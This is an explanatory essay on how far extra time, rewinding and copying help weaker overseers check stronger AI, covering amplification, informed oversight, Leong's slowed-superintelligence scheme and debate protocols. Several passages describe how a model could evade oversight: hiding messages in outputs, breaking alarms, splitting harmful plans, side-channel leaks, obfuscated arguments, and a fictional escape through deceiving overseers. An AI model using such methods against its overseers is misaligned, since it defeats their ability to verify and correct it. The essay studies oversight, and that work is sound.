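# How far extra thinking time helps people and weaker systems oversee smarter AI

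## Arguments over whether time can substitute for ability

An overseer (the person, group or weaker AI system that checks a model's output and decides what happens next) can slow or pause the model to get more time to think, but this doesn't change the overseer's underlying ability. The question of whether enough time can let a weaker mind match a better one predates today's AI systems, and much of its vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

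### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many general domains, and he distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do "all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several orders of magnitude. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation (a working software copy of a human brain) running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

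A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Because no example is known, Bostrom explains the idea by analogy, saying that its intelligence is at least as far above human intelligence as human intelligence is above that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

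An overseer who slows a model a thousandfold becomes something like a speed superintelligence relative to that model. Running many copies of a trusted weaker model creates a collective instead. Neither approach improves the quality of thinking, so how far they help depends on how much of the work of better thinkers could also be done by faster or more numerous ones.

Bostrom argues that any of these systems could, given enough time, develop the technology to create the others, so their "indirect reach" is equal. Present-day humans have the same indirect reach if they can eventually build some form of superintelligence. "Direct reach" is what a system can do as it stands, and he doubts that the systems have a definite ranking here, since much depends on how fast the fast system is and how clever the clever one is. He tentatively suggests that speed suits long chains of steps that must be done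 in order, that numbers suit tasks that can be divided into parts, and that quality could solve problems that are, for practical purposes, beyond the other two. Oversight depends mostly on direct reach, because an overseer who spends the extra time building a smarter overseer then has a second powerful system to check.

The problems he has in mind have many interdependent parts and no solution steps that can be verified separately, so nobody can work through them piecemeal. They might include some strategy, some art and some scientific breakthroughs. He doubts that an office building full of hack writers could have equalled *In Search of Lost Time*, which one recluse wrote. He thinks a loosely organised collective would fail at some problems that a quality superintelligence could solve, but says only that a speed superintelligence might "perhaps" succeed at them.

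His other evidence comes from neurology. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise simple tunes but function normally in most other respects, which suggests that some talents depend on dedicated circuitry rather than general processing power. But I think someone with amusia could tell whether two melodies match if they had the written scores and an afternoon to compare them note by note. The extra time would help because someone else has already invented a notation that lets them read the melodies, whereas spending another afternoon listening would not help.

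Whether speed can substitute for numbers is less contentious. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes from October 2014, argues that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can. A collective has to divide the task and communicate between the parts, and it cannot finish any single piece of work as quickly. A person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people find it only a bit sooner than one would. The notes consider one counterexample, the variety of knowledge and approaches in a group, but set it aside because one fast system could try varied approaches at different times. That reasoning holds for a mind that can change its approach, but it is uncertain whether a weak overseer can.

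### The alien message and the chimpanzee

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story about how much a vast advantage in time helps. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker, one per second, each brightening or dimming by a factor of exactly 256. The flickering stops after a month and a half, when 4,194,304 bits have arrived. Scientists notice that the sequence nearly repeats every 16,384 bits, and over the following years they theorize that it is a picture projected from a five-dimensional space. A second picture comes ten years after the first and confirms the theory. By the fifth, the pictures look almost exactly as predicted.

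Millennia later the humans realise that the alien senders are trying to teach them the word "rock" and are not very bright. They have also concluded that their own universe is a simulation on the aliens' computer. So they pretend to be stupid, talk their way onto the aliens' internet, and trick an alien into mixing vials of proteins that assemble into nanomachines. Measured from the start of the conversation, this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, a ratio of about sixty billion to one.

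Yudkowsky's stated moral is about evidence. He says that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently, and that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple. He complains that when people hear that the information in a message is "bounded", they assume the bound must be of a familiar size.

The story is fiction, and it is also weak as an argument about time. Its humans are both faster and smarter than their overseers, a point made in its last line, so the effect of speed can't be separated from the effect of intelligence. It also gives the extra time to the humans, while the question here is whether extra time helps overseers. The aliens own the hardware and could have slowed the simulation drastically, reading every bit at leisure. One detail suggests this might have helped them. The humans work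 out that the aliens' Einsteins may be no better than human undergraduates, and that such minds could still collect enough data to build a technological civilisation, "in tens of their millennia perhaps". Within the story, at least, less intelligent minds reach the same science by taking longer.

The opposing argument is that a chimpanzee given a million years would still not discover relativity, because it would still have only chimpanzee thoughts. Bostrom supplies the best evidence for this view. Nonhuman animals lack complex structured language, plan poorly over long periods and have little abstract reasoning, and he argues that neither slowness nor small numbers fully explains these limits. Elephants and whales probably exceed humans in raw computational power. Neither ants, which live in large, well-ordered societies, nor chimpanzees that people have trained intensively show anything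 like human thought. By contrast, small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers show many of the distinctly human abilities in full.

The standard reply is that a chimpanzee is the wrong stand-in for the overseer, because humans, and perhaps current AI models, are general reasoners. They can learn new concepts, write things down, and build notations for what they cannot grasp immediately. Lester Leong, a writer on the forum LessWrong who wants to contain superintelligence by slowing it down, relies heavily on this reply. He grants that a chimpanzee could never list the ways humans might wipe out chimpanzees, because destroying a habitat through economic policy involves ideas it cannot form. But he thinks a general reasoner can form new ideas and mostly needs time to do so. He admits that he cannot prove this and calls it the central crux.

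The mathematical argument that time can substitute for ability is correct but proves rather little about oversight. A universal computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory, so a patient person with a pencil could use a stronger model's weights to work out its next word by hand. If that took a trillion multiplications, at one a second the person would need about 32,000 years. They would then have the stronger model's output but no better grounds for trusting it, because reproducing an output is a different task from judging it.

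Leong also remarks that chimpanzees did eventually solve the problem of competing with humans, by evolving into them. Humans and chimpanzees actually descend from a common ancestor, but that error matters less than the reasoning. Evolution built a different brain rather than giving an old one more time, which is indirect reach in Bostrom's terms.

The chimpanzee argument shows that extra time doesn't help a mind below some level of generality. The reply therefore needs a further premise, that human overseers are above that level for every problem that matters. Bostrom doubts this in at least one area, philosophy. He speculates that philosophers have made such unsteady progress on the eternal problems because the human cortex is unsuited to the work.

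### Amplification: staying one slow step ahead

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, based a training scheme on the optimistic premise that time can substitute for ability. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) gives a clear, short account of it. Training a model to imitate human judgement closely is fairly safe but limits its ability to near the human level. Rewarding it for results removes that limit but risks training it to pursue something other than what its developers intended. Christiano wants to avoid this trade-off with a model that surpasses the human level while learning only from a trustworthy overseer.

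Cotra's example is a personal assistant. A human, H, first trains a model, A[0], to do the job as H would. A[0] has no talents that H lacks, but it is much faster, and H can run many copies of it. When H takes on a harder request, H delegates parts of it to the copies. One finds a time for the client's team meetings, another orders lunch, and another balances the budget. H quickly gets back answers about as good as H would have reached alone over a longer period, and combines them. Cotra calls this team Amplify(H, A[0]). It uses far more time and money per decision than a single copy of A[0] but makes much better decisions.

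Next comes distillation. Developers train a new model, A[1], to reproduce the team's decisions directly, without the team's long deliberation. H then works with copies of A[1], that stronger team trains A[2], and the cycle repeats:

A[t+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[t]))

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, improved by the same method in a narrow setting. Its neural network suggested moves, and a slow search through the game tree used those suggestions to find better ones. The network was then trained to predict the outcome of the search.

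A commenter on Cotra's post worked out how fast the overseer grows in a simple case. Suppose A[0] can do nothing useful and H uses two copies of the current model in each round. Then A[n], the model after n rounds, in effect imitates a group of 2^n − 1 people. Ten rounds give 1,023 people, and twenty give about a million. In this version, the overseer never has to bridge a large capability gap (the difference in ability that would remain if both sides had equal time). In each round, the slow team only has to beat one fast copy of the latest model.

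Cotra writes that for this to work, distillation and amplification must both preserve the overseer's aims. There must also be "some threshold of general capability" above which a person with similarly intelligent assistants and unlimited memory and time can eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could. At least some human experts must be above that threshold. The reply to the chimpanzee argument makes the same claim, but here a training method depends on it. Cotra offers no proof, but reports that a non-profit, Ought, was gathering evidence on it.

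The earliest experiments could not settle whether time can substitute for ability. In OpenAI's *Amplifying AI training*, the researchers amplified an algorithm's training signal instead of a person's. They explained that tasks beyond human scale were too hard for a prototype and that using a real person would introduce complications. Such an experiment can show that the training loop runs, but not how far people can take it.

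### What a smarter overseer can still miss

Christiano noticed that a slow team may not be able to oversee the model it trains well, even if the team is smarter than the model, and he called this the informed oversight problem. *Informed oversight*, a 2016 entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, describes a strong agent B that oversees a weak agent A. A produces an output y, whose real worth to B is U(y), and B gives A a reward B(y). If B(y) is a good estimate of U(y) even given everything A knows, then A does best by doing what B wants. But A may have had thoughts while producing y that B never had.

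One of the entry's examples is a picture of a cat. B wants pictures with no hidden messages, but A can hide a message in the pixels where B cannot find it. B must then give clean and tampered pictures the same score, so it either rewards tampered pictures or fails to reward clean ones.

The clearest example uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, very hard to reverse. SHA-256, a standard tool for fingerprinting files, is one. Suppose O is a one-way function and B dislikes any output equal to O(111x), where the input is three 1s followed by some string x. A can produce such an output instantly, but it looks like random noise to B. Being smarter than A does not help B unless B is smart enough to break the function.

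If x has n bits and B can only guess, B needs about 2^n tries to find it. Ten more bits multiply the work by 1,024, so 1,000 times as much time lets B search for an x about ten bits longer. A can cancel that advantage by adding ten bits, which takes almost no extra work. By contrast, when the work of checking grows as the square of the size, as in comparing every line of a document with every other line, 1,000 times as much time lets B check a document about 32 times as long.

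| Extra time for the overseer | Longer hidden string it can search, if each bit doubles the work | Larger document it can check, if work grows as the square |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 bits | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 10 bits | 32 times |
| 1 million times | 20 bits | 1,000 times |
| 60 billion times (Yudkowsky's aliens and humans) | 36 bits | about 250,000 times |

The two columns describe different worlds. In the right-hand one, patience gets the overseer a long way, and in the left-hand one it gets almost nowhere, with the same mind and the same clock. Ability acts elsewhere in the sum. A cleverer overseer who found a method needing only 2^(n/2) tries would double the length of string within reach, whatever the budget. (Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so such a method is conceivable for any particular function.)

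Real oversight may not always resemble the left-hand column, since the example is artificial and some related cases are milder. In another case on the Arbital page, A fills in part of a Sudoku grid that has many possible solutions, and B cannot tell whether the grid can be completed. A can show B the rest. Similarly, if B *wants* an output of the form O(111x), A can reveal x and B can check it in one step. A commenter there pointed out that in these cases a short proof exists that the output is good, and B can reward A for producing it. With the hidden message, or an unwanted O(111x), the only short proof that can exist is one that the output is *bad*, and A, who alone has it, has no reason to reveal it. Debate is based on the idea of having a second AI look for such proof, and its formal guarantees are covered under "What rewinding and copying gain in formal proofs".

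The Arbital entry suggests that B could look at A's thought processes as well as its output. If B has the model's weights and can rerun the exact computation that produced y, the record of that computation contains x, and B no longer needs 2^n guesses to find it. The hard part is then recognising x among the numbers inside the network, which the entry concedes requires some understanding of A's mental architecture.

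Christiano gives the example of a model that guards a computer system and earns reward whenever its owner sees no sign of an attack. It can do this by defending the system or by breaking the alarms. Christiano argues against having the overseer refuse every action whose rationale it cannot follow, because some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and a developer who forbids them all will lose to developers who do not. It is also unclear what such a rule would require, since every action has some consequences that nobody has traced.

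The expense of a slow overseer raises a similar worry. If the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the model, checking every output during training multiplies the bill by eleven. To spend less on the overseer than on the model, the developer has to check fewer than one output in ten. Sceptics doubt that a model trained this way will keep up with one trained on a cheap, simple reward. A model can learn an accurate internal picture of a simple reward and test many candidate actions against it. If it faces an elaborate overseer instead, it has to use capacity on a rough imitation of the overseer, can try fewer candidates, and may search less well as a result. Christiano replies that a tenfold slowdown could still be small compared with what developers would lose by giving up reinforcement learning (training by reward) altogether. Both sides are arguing from intuition. The sceptics' argument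 seems to me stronger for large multiples, because the overseer becomes more expensive with the extra time it needs to be trustworthy.

### Leong's slowed superintelligence

Amplification keeps the gap in ability between overseers and AI small, whereas Leong would allow a gap of any size and rely only on giving the overseers more time. In June 2024 he suggested running very capable AI on physically slow computers, built from DNA, enzymes or chemical reactions, so that nobody could speed it up past a fixed limit. He asks readers to imagine a plant that takes 30 or 40 years to produce a theory as good as relativity. The theory would be worth having, and people would have plenty of time to examine the plant.

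Leong backs this with a formula in which total intelligence equals quality times speed times the number of agents. But the formula assumes the point in dispute, because if the three quantities multiply, a thousandfold loss of speed cancels a thousandfold gain in quality, and the chimpanzee catches up once someone speeds it up enough. Bostrom, from whom Leong takes the three terms, does not claim that they multiply. There is also a practical difficulty, since Leong expects that developers would begin the training on fast modern hardware and transfer the system afterwards, which means a fast version would exist for a while.

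One early commenter pointed out that slowing an ordinary computer would be easier. Leong agreed that this should be possible in theory and would make a good test. But he worried that some future design might be efficient enough to think quickly even on old machines, and that a simulated slow environment would be easier to escape from. In the same reply, he outlined an experiment that would pit a stronger model on a slower clock against a weaker model on a faster one. He later ran it in the strategy game StarCraft II (see "Games played with unequal thinking time").

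His "finite game" argument of 2026 is more ambitious. It concerns superintelligence of any strength, up to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a perfect learner that no real computer can run. Leong compares the overseer to a guard outside a room that holds a genius. The guard cannot guess the genius's plan, but if the room has one door and one window, the guard need only watch those. The physical world has more exits, and on his account still a finite number. Greater intelligence helps the genius pick the best exit sooner without adding any exits to the list. Leong calls the argument a conjecture and sets out eight assumptions so that critics can attack them one at a time:

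- A1: A finite region with finite energy has a finite number of distinguishable states (physicists call this the Bekenstein bound).
- A2: A finite description can state any goal the superintelligence might pursue.
- A3: The weaker agent is a universal computer and can compute anything computable, given time.
- A4: Known physics is substantially complete wherever it bears on catastrophe.
- A5: The weaker agent controls the superintelligence's interface with the world.
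- A6: The speed advantage is large enough for the weaker agent to work through the possibilities between one action and the next, and the actions come slowly enough for people to intervene physically.
- A7: The weaker agent can recognise a catastrophic outcome, such as everyone being dead or the off switch being disabled.
- A8: The weaker agent is itself approximately aligned, roughly as today's models are.

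A6 points out that an overseer needs time to carry out a response as well as to think of it, which other discussions of speed tend to skip. Thinking time depends on how fast the overseer is relative to the superintelligence, but a software patch takes minutes, a manufactured countermeasure takes days, and institutions take weeks. An overseer a trillion times faster than a superintelligence that acts every nanosecond could think of the right response and never have time to carry it out. Leong therefore wants the superintelligence's actions to be about a month apart, where one action might be a 50-page mathematical proof.

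Because nobody can examine every possible 50-page document, Leong suggests having the superintelligence output its document one bit at a time, with the overseer approving or vetoing each bit. Each bit has only two possible values, and Leong calculates that examining every continuation 60 bits ahead would take roughly 10^18 operations, which he considers feasible at the speeds he proposes.

The count is right: 2^60 is about 1.15 × 10^18. At his rate of one bit every 1.3 seconds, an exhaustive search needs a machine that performs nearly 10^18 operations a second, which the largest supercomputers can do. But sixty bits is seven and a half bytes, enough for only seven characters of plain text, such as the word "nuclear". Over a month the superintelligence would send about two million bits, so the search covers about 0.003 per cent of the message at a time.

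It also covers less than that, because 10^18 operations are only enough to *list* the continuations at one operation each, and the overseer must also judge them. Suppose one judgement takes 10^12 operations, on the order of what a very large language model uses for a single word. Then 10^18 operations allow a million judgements, which is 20 bits, or two and a half characters. A machine 1,000 times faster would add ten bits, a little over one character. As in the left-hand column of the table, the overseer's work doubles with every bit, and the superintelligence can write a longer message.

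Leong also claims that a single bit carries at most one bit of strategic content. This is correct but not very reassuring, because many bits together can hide what no single bit reveals. Two million bits make a quarter of a megabyte, enough for a sizeable program. Whether that program contains a planted flaw depends on what all the bits do together, so an overseer who has approved every one of them may still not know. A finite number of possibilities can also be too large to check. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible outputs, and no computer will ever list them all. Yudkowsky's complaint about people who hear "bounded" and picture something manageable applies here. Leong does grant that the number of distinct routes to catastrophe is an empirical question.

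One commenter argued that the superintelligence would break a harmful plan into harmless-looking pieces, and that it does not have to fit the whole plan into 60 bits. Leong replied that the overseer does not judge each piece in isolation. He imagines a message to the US military's strategic command that authorises a contingency plan and then confirms the release of "strategic", with the next word still to come. By then few continuations are plausible, and the overseer can disable the launch mechanism before the word arrives. The reply is reasonable, but it changes the method. Exhaustive search was supposed to make understanding unnecessary, and an overseer who weighs plausible endings in light of everything written so far is relying on understanding. The example is also an easy one because the danger is plain in the text, while the commenter was asking about messages in which it is not.

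The same critic raised the possibility of catastrophes that happen at the speed of an electronic switch. Leong answered that the overseer inspects each bit before it passes the interface and that the superintelligence cannot directly operate any switch, so the overseer would have to miss every step leading to the catastrophe, not just the last one. He conceded that a single piece of output might in theory set off a catastrophe without warning, but thought this highly unlikely in practice.

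He said the interface should ideally include every channel through which the system could affect the world. Signals could still leak through power consumption, electromagnetic emissions or timing, and he suggests guarding against this with shielding and optical isolation, which high-security computing already uses. He thinks even an undetected leak would not be fatal, because whoever received the signal would still have to act physically, in steps that a much faster defender could observe. He conceded that the scheme offers no protection against a superintelligence that is already running unconfined.

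Leong had written that laboratories race because nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe at any speed. Another commenter doubted the economics of his method, arguing that most companies expect to find safe methods that are faster. Leong defends the delay by arguing that civilisation absorbs great discoveries slowly anyway, so one verified breakthrough a month would be plenty. That may be true for proofs and drug designs, but it is harder to believe for customer service or cyber defence, where a correct answer next month is worth very little.

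Leong's highest-ranked proposal is an experiment on two models with a known gap in ability, in which the weaker one runs at increasing speeds and looks for the stronger one's hidden strategies. If its detection rate climbs towards 100 per cent, time is substituting for ability. If the rate levels off lower down, no amount of speed will expose the remaining strategies.

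## What rewinding and copying gain in formal proofs

An overseer who holds a model's weights can take extra time, and can also rewind the model or question several copies of it separately. Rewinding restores a saved earlier state, so the model has no memory of what came after. How much these powers help is hard to measure with real AI systems, but it is known exactly in cryptography.

### A secret that one rewind reveals

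In 1989 the German cryptographer Claus Schnorr published a method by which someone can prove that they know a secret number w without disclosing it. Everyone knows a number g, whose powers repeat after q steps for some prime q, and everyone knows the value of g^w. Working back from g^w to w is very hard. For a 256-bit secret, the standard general methods need about 2^128 steps. The proof takes three messages:

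1. The prover picks a random number r and sends the commitment g^r.
2. The checker sends a random challenge c.
3. The prover sends the answer z = r + cw, keeping only the remainder after division by q.

The checker then confirms that g^z equals g^r × (g^w)^c, as the rules of exponents require.

If q = 11, w = 7 and r = 3, the challenge c = 2 gives the answer z = 3 + 14 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11. Powers of 2 modulo 23 would work for this example, since they repeat after 11 steps. The answer 6 does not reveal w, because every possible w has some r that gives the same answer, such as w = 1 with r = 4, or w = 2 with r = 2. The commitment determines which r is right, but only someone who can already undo the powers of g can find that r from it. A record of the exchange would not persuade a third party either, since anyone can forge one by choosing c and z first and then working backwards to a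 matching commitment.

Now suppose the checker can rewind the prover to the moment after the commitment and send the challenge 5 instead. The prover still has r = 3, so the answer is 3 + 35 = 38, which leaves 5. The checker has two equations, 6 = r + 2w and 5 = r + 5w, and subtracting one from the other removes r:

w = (6 − 5)/(2 − 5) = 1/(−3) = 7

The last step uses arithmetic modulo 11, where −3 is the same as 8, and 8 × 7 = 56 leaves 1.

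One rewind exposes a secret of any length, even though the checker is no cleverer than before. A thousand times as much computing would have let it attack a secret only about 20 bits longer. Cryptographers even define a party as knowing a secret if an efficient procedure that may rewind the party can extract it. Someone who doesn't know the secret w can prepare for a single challenge by working backwards, but anyone able to answer two challenges from the same commitment could calculate w.

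The method works only if the prover is restored to the same state, including the same r. If the prover picks a fresh r the second time, the two equations have three unknowns. The prover must also answer both times. If it answers only one challenge in a hundred, the checker needs about 200 attempts, and if it stops answering, the checker learns nothing.

The overseer of an AI model can restore the model's state exactly, including the random seed. But a language model's answers to two questions don't lie on a known line whose slope is what the model is hiding, so the overseer needs another way for two answers to expose a lie. Research on debate offers one, since the answers may contradict each other.

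### Debate before a judge with little time

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them compete in a zero-sum debate before a human judge. Each system answers a question, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that said the most true and useful things.

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, says that there are 82,026 primes up to 2^20, which is one too many. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range. If she correctly says 43,390, she is committed to 38,636 in the upper half, which really has 38,635. Her opponent Bob points to the upper half, she splits that in two, and they repeat this until, after 20 rounds, they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and test whether that number is prime. Doubling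 the range adds only one round.

Irving and colleagues proved that, with optimal play, a judge who works in polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE. Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if that takes exponential time. It includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps, as long as a description of one moment stays short. A judge who only checks finished solutions can decide the problems in NP, which are those whose solutions have a short proof.

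Go also shows why the method works. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but can watch two champions finish the game and count the score. Similarly, the full justification for an answer is an exponentially large tree of arguments and counterarguments, but the judge sees only the path that two strong opponents chose.

The judge does not even need to read all of that path. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the judge's own checking procedure is expressed as a logic circuit. Alice writes out the value of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the gate's output and its two inputs, which come to log₂(m) + 3 bits for a circuit of m gates, or 23 bits for a million gates. The paper estimates that the judge reads around 20 bits for a million-bit question, regardless of its difficulty.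 That is a little low, since a checking circuit whose size is the cube of the question's length would require 63 bits, but this is still very little reading.

In theory, the judge's time is hardly a constraint. Almost all the difficulty falls on the debaters, and these proofs assume they have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and base their case for debate on a separate claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Whether that is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

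### Questioning a copy from an earlier moment

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates that OpenAI researchers held in late 2019. People stood in for the AI systems and debated puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. ("Debate experiments with limited judges" covers how well the judges did.) It was hard to get the dishonest debaters to commit to a definite position.

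In one puzzle, an iceberg with an air bubble inside floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with its air. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill. The water would spill if the combined displacement of ice and air increased, but it doesn't. The debater could defend whichever step was attacked by choosing the meaning that made it true, and the honest side had only 250 characters to explain the trick.

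The remedy is cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from the moment it wrote the disputed words. The copy does not know which step is under attack. The questioner can repeat the question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If the copies say that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the conclusion that the water spills. If they say that it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim about displacement. If they disagree, the judge sees the contradiction. Because the copies cannot talk to each other, they cannot coordinate on whatever meaning is convenient at the time, and they can be relied on to agree only if the original had already settled on a meaning.

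A debater can also evade a question. Barnes and colleagues hoped the honest side could rephrase the question and then show the judge the evasion, but they thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

Cross-examination also raises the theoretical limit from PSPACE to NEXP. Splitting a computation in half works as long as Alice can write down its state at the midpoint. If the computation takes 2^n steps and its memory is too large to write down, she can describe the midpoint only vaguely, and her description may fit exponentially many states. Some of these states follow from the starting state and others lead to the ending she claims, but none does both, and Bob cannot tell which half to attack.

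Copying lets Bob ask a copy of Alice from the start of the debate for any single bit, such as the 5,012th bit of memory at step one billion. If such copies favour one answer on each bit, those answers form a table of every bit of every state, as if Alice had published the entire computation in advance. The table leads to a false result, so it contains a wrong step, and Bob steers the debate there. If Alice tries to escape at the last moment by stating a different bit from the one in the table, Bob questions fresh copies until one contradicts her.

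NEXP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. For a question of 100 bits, the proof could be 2^100 symbols long, which is more than 10^30 and too many for anyone to write out. NEXP includes all of PSPACE, and complexity theorists believe it is much larger. The judge still works in polynomial time, but Bob has to know what Alice's copies would answer. Barnes and colleagues justify this assumption by making the two debaters copies of each other.

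People cannot forget on request, so the researchers looked for games that would give similar incentives. They named one for machine-learning systems and designed two for humans:

- **Good-faith backtracking.** If a debater's answer about an earlier statement surprises the opponent, the two return to the round where the statement appeared. The debater settles on an answer, and they replay the debate from there. A debate that finishes without backtracking shows that each side could predict the other's answers. A losing player could backtrack almost endlessly, hence the need for good faith.
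- **Teams of two.** Each debater has a partner waiting outside the room. When A suspects B of changing a meaning, B's partner reads the debate only up to the disputed words and answers the same question. A's partner then reads the whole debate and guesses which of the two answers came from outside. A correct guess wins the debate.

Barnes and colleagues had not tried the team version, and a commenter found a flaw in it. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should challenge immediately.

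AI systems are easy to copy, but training them for cross-examination may never produce a stable strategy. Barnes and colleagues compare cross-examination to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of one another and teammates lose unless they make the same move. Each player has to be predictable to its partner but unpredictable to opponents who think in exactly the same way. Barnes and colleagues suspected that this game has no equilibrium for training to reach.

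### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

Copying a debater exposes when it knows more than it admits, but doesn't help against an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument so large that neither debater can find the flawed step.

The standard example concerns a number x that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but no publicly known method finds its factors quickly on an ordinary computer. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one interval, but he can't tell which without factoring x. Questioning copies of Alice does not help him, because they all give the same answers and know no more than she does. Unlike the prover in Schnorr's protocol, they have no w for Bob to extract.

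Alice can construct such an argument for any false claim F. She picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, as far as either debater can tell, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these steps is false, and which one depends on whether A is true. She can split each step in the same way, using new statements. After 20 rounds there are about a million steps and only one is false, so a judge who checks a step at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

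Such arguments also arise by accident. Elizabeth Barnes once played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was confident that, without friction, they must squirt equally far, because any difference would make a perpetual motion machine possible. On the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. On the honest side, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not say where.

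### Writing the whole argument down

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscated arguments by having Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest Bob can always find the mistake by going through the steps himself. The honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, but the number of human judgements stays the same.

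The paper also compares the judge's work with and without copies. Without cross-examination, the debaters find the disputed step by repeated halving, and the judge reads a full description of the computation's memory, of size S, in each round. The judge's time then grows as S × log T, where T is the number of steps in the computation. With cross-examination, it grows as l × log T, where l is the length of a single question to a human. For a computation of a billion steps with a million bits of memory and questions of 1,000 bits, the judge does about 30 million units of work without copies and 30,000 with them, ignoring constant factors. For a language model, the copying can be as simple as deleting earlier messages from its context.

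This saves a lot of time but doesn't increase the judge's ability. A judge who checks one step can settle whatever patient people could settle by checking every step, but still can't settle a question whose argument those people couldn't follow. The paper concedes that very powerful systems may do work for which there is no argument of manageable length that humans can check.

People also disagree with one another, so the paper has a version in which human judgement is partly random. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and she excludes one because she expects three-quarters of human raters to see a serious flaw in it. Bob can challenge that figure, and the protocol then polls actual raters. The guarantee is useful only if small errors in such estimates cannot together change the conclusion. A constant K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to these errors, and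 the number of raters polled grows as K².

The number of human judgements does not depend on T, so longer arguments do not require more, but it can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, one challenge takes about 20 million human judgements. A practical version could presumably need far fewer, since the constants were chosen for a proof.

### The price of fragile arguments

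Writing everything down gives up one of debate's main attractions, which was avoiding that work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brings back the splitting of claims but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim where she thinks his probability is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. She earns points only if she gets the direction of his error right.

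Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, and neither side knows which one is false. Bob gives each a one-in-ten chance of being false. Whichever subclaim she picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only a tenth. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about a hundredth. When neither side can find the flaw, Bob wins. In the last round, a human judges evidence that the protocol obtains by questioning Alice, who has no memory of the debate, as in cross-examination.

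However, Bob can also beat a true argument by doubting every part of it a little. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that survives small doubts, which the authors call stable. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, where ρ (rho) measures how fragile the argument is. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. Refuting the claim requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. For a mathematical proof that needs all of its 99 steps, ρ is 99. The authors suggest leaving mathematical claims to computer proof checkers and using debate for the rest.

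An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the co-authors found and fixed. The corrected version is dated July 2026. The theorem's guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. Bob's effort also grows by a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

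The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists but doesn't give a way to find it. It builds the strategy with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, and according to the paper, nobody can run this procedure. Training would have to find the strategy by other means.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Bob first checks how fragile Alice's argument is, and she loses at once if its fragility, ρ, is above an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with odds calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues there. If Alice is lying, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on another lie. After d levels of splitting, a single debate catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so the overseer needs about ρ^d debates to be confident. The guarantee covers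 every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

| Argument resting on 99 papers or steps | ρ | Debates needed with 5 levels | Debates needed with 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support a majority claim | about 4 | about 1,000 | about 1 million |
| 50 of 99 papers support a majority claim | 50 | about 310 million | about 10^17 |
| All 99 steps of a proof must hold | 99 | about 9.5 billion | about 10^20 |

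(The figures leave out a modest factor for how certain the overseer wants to be.)

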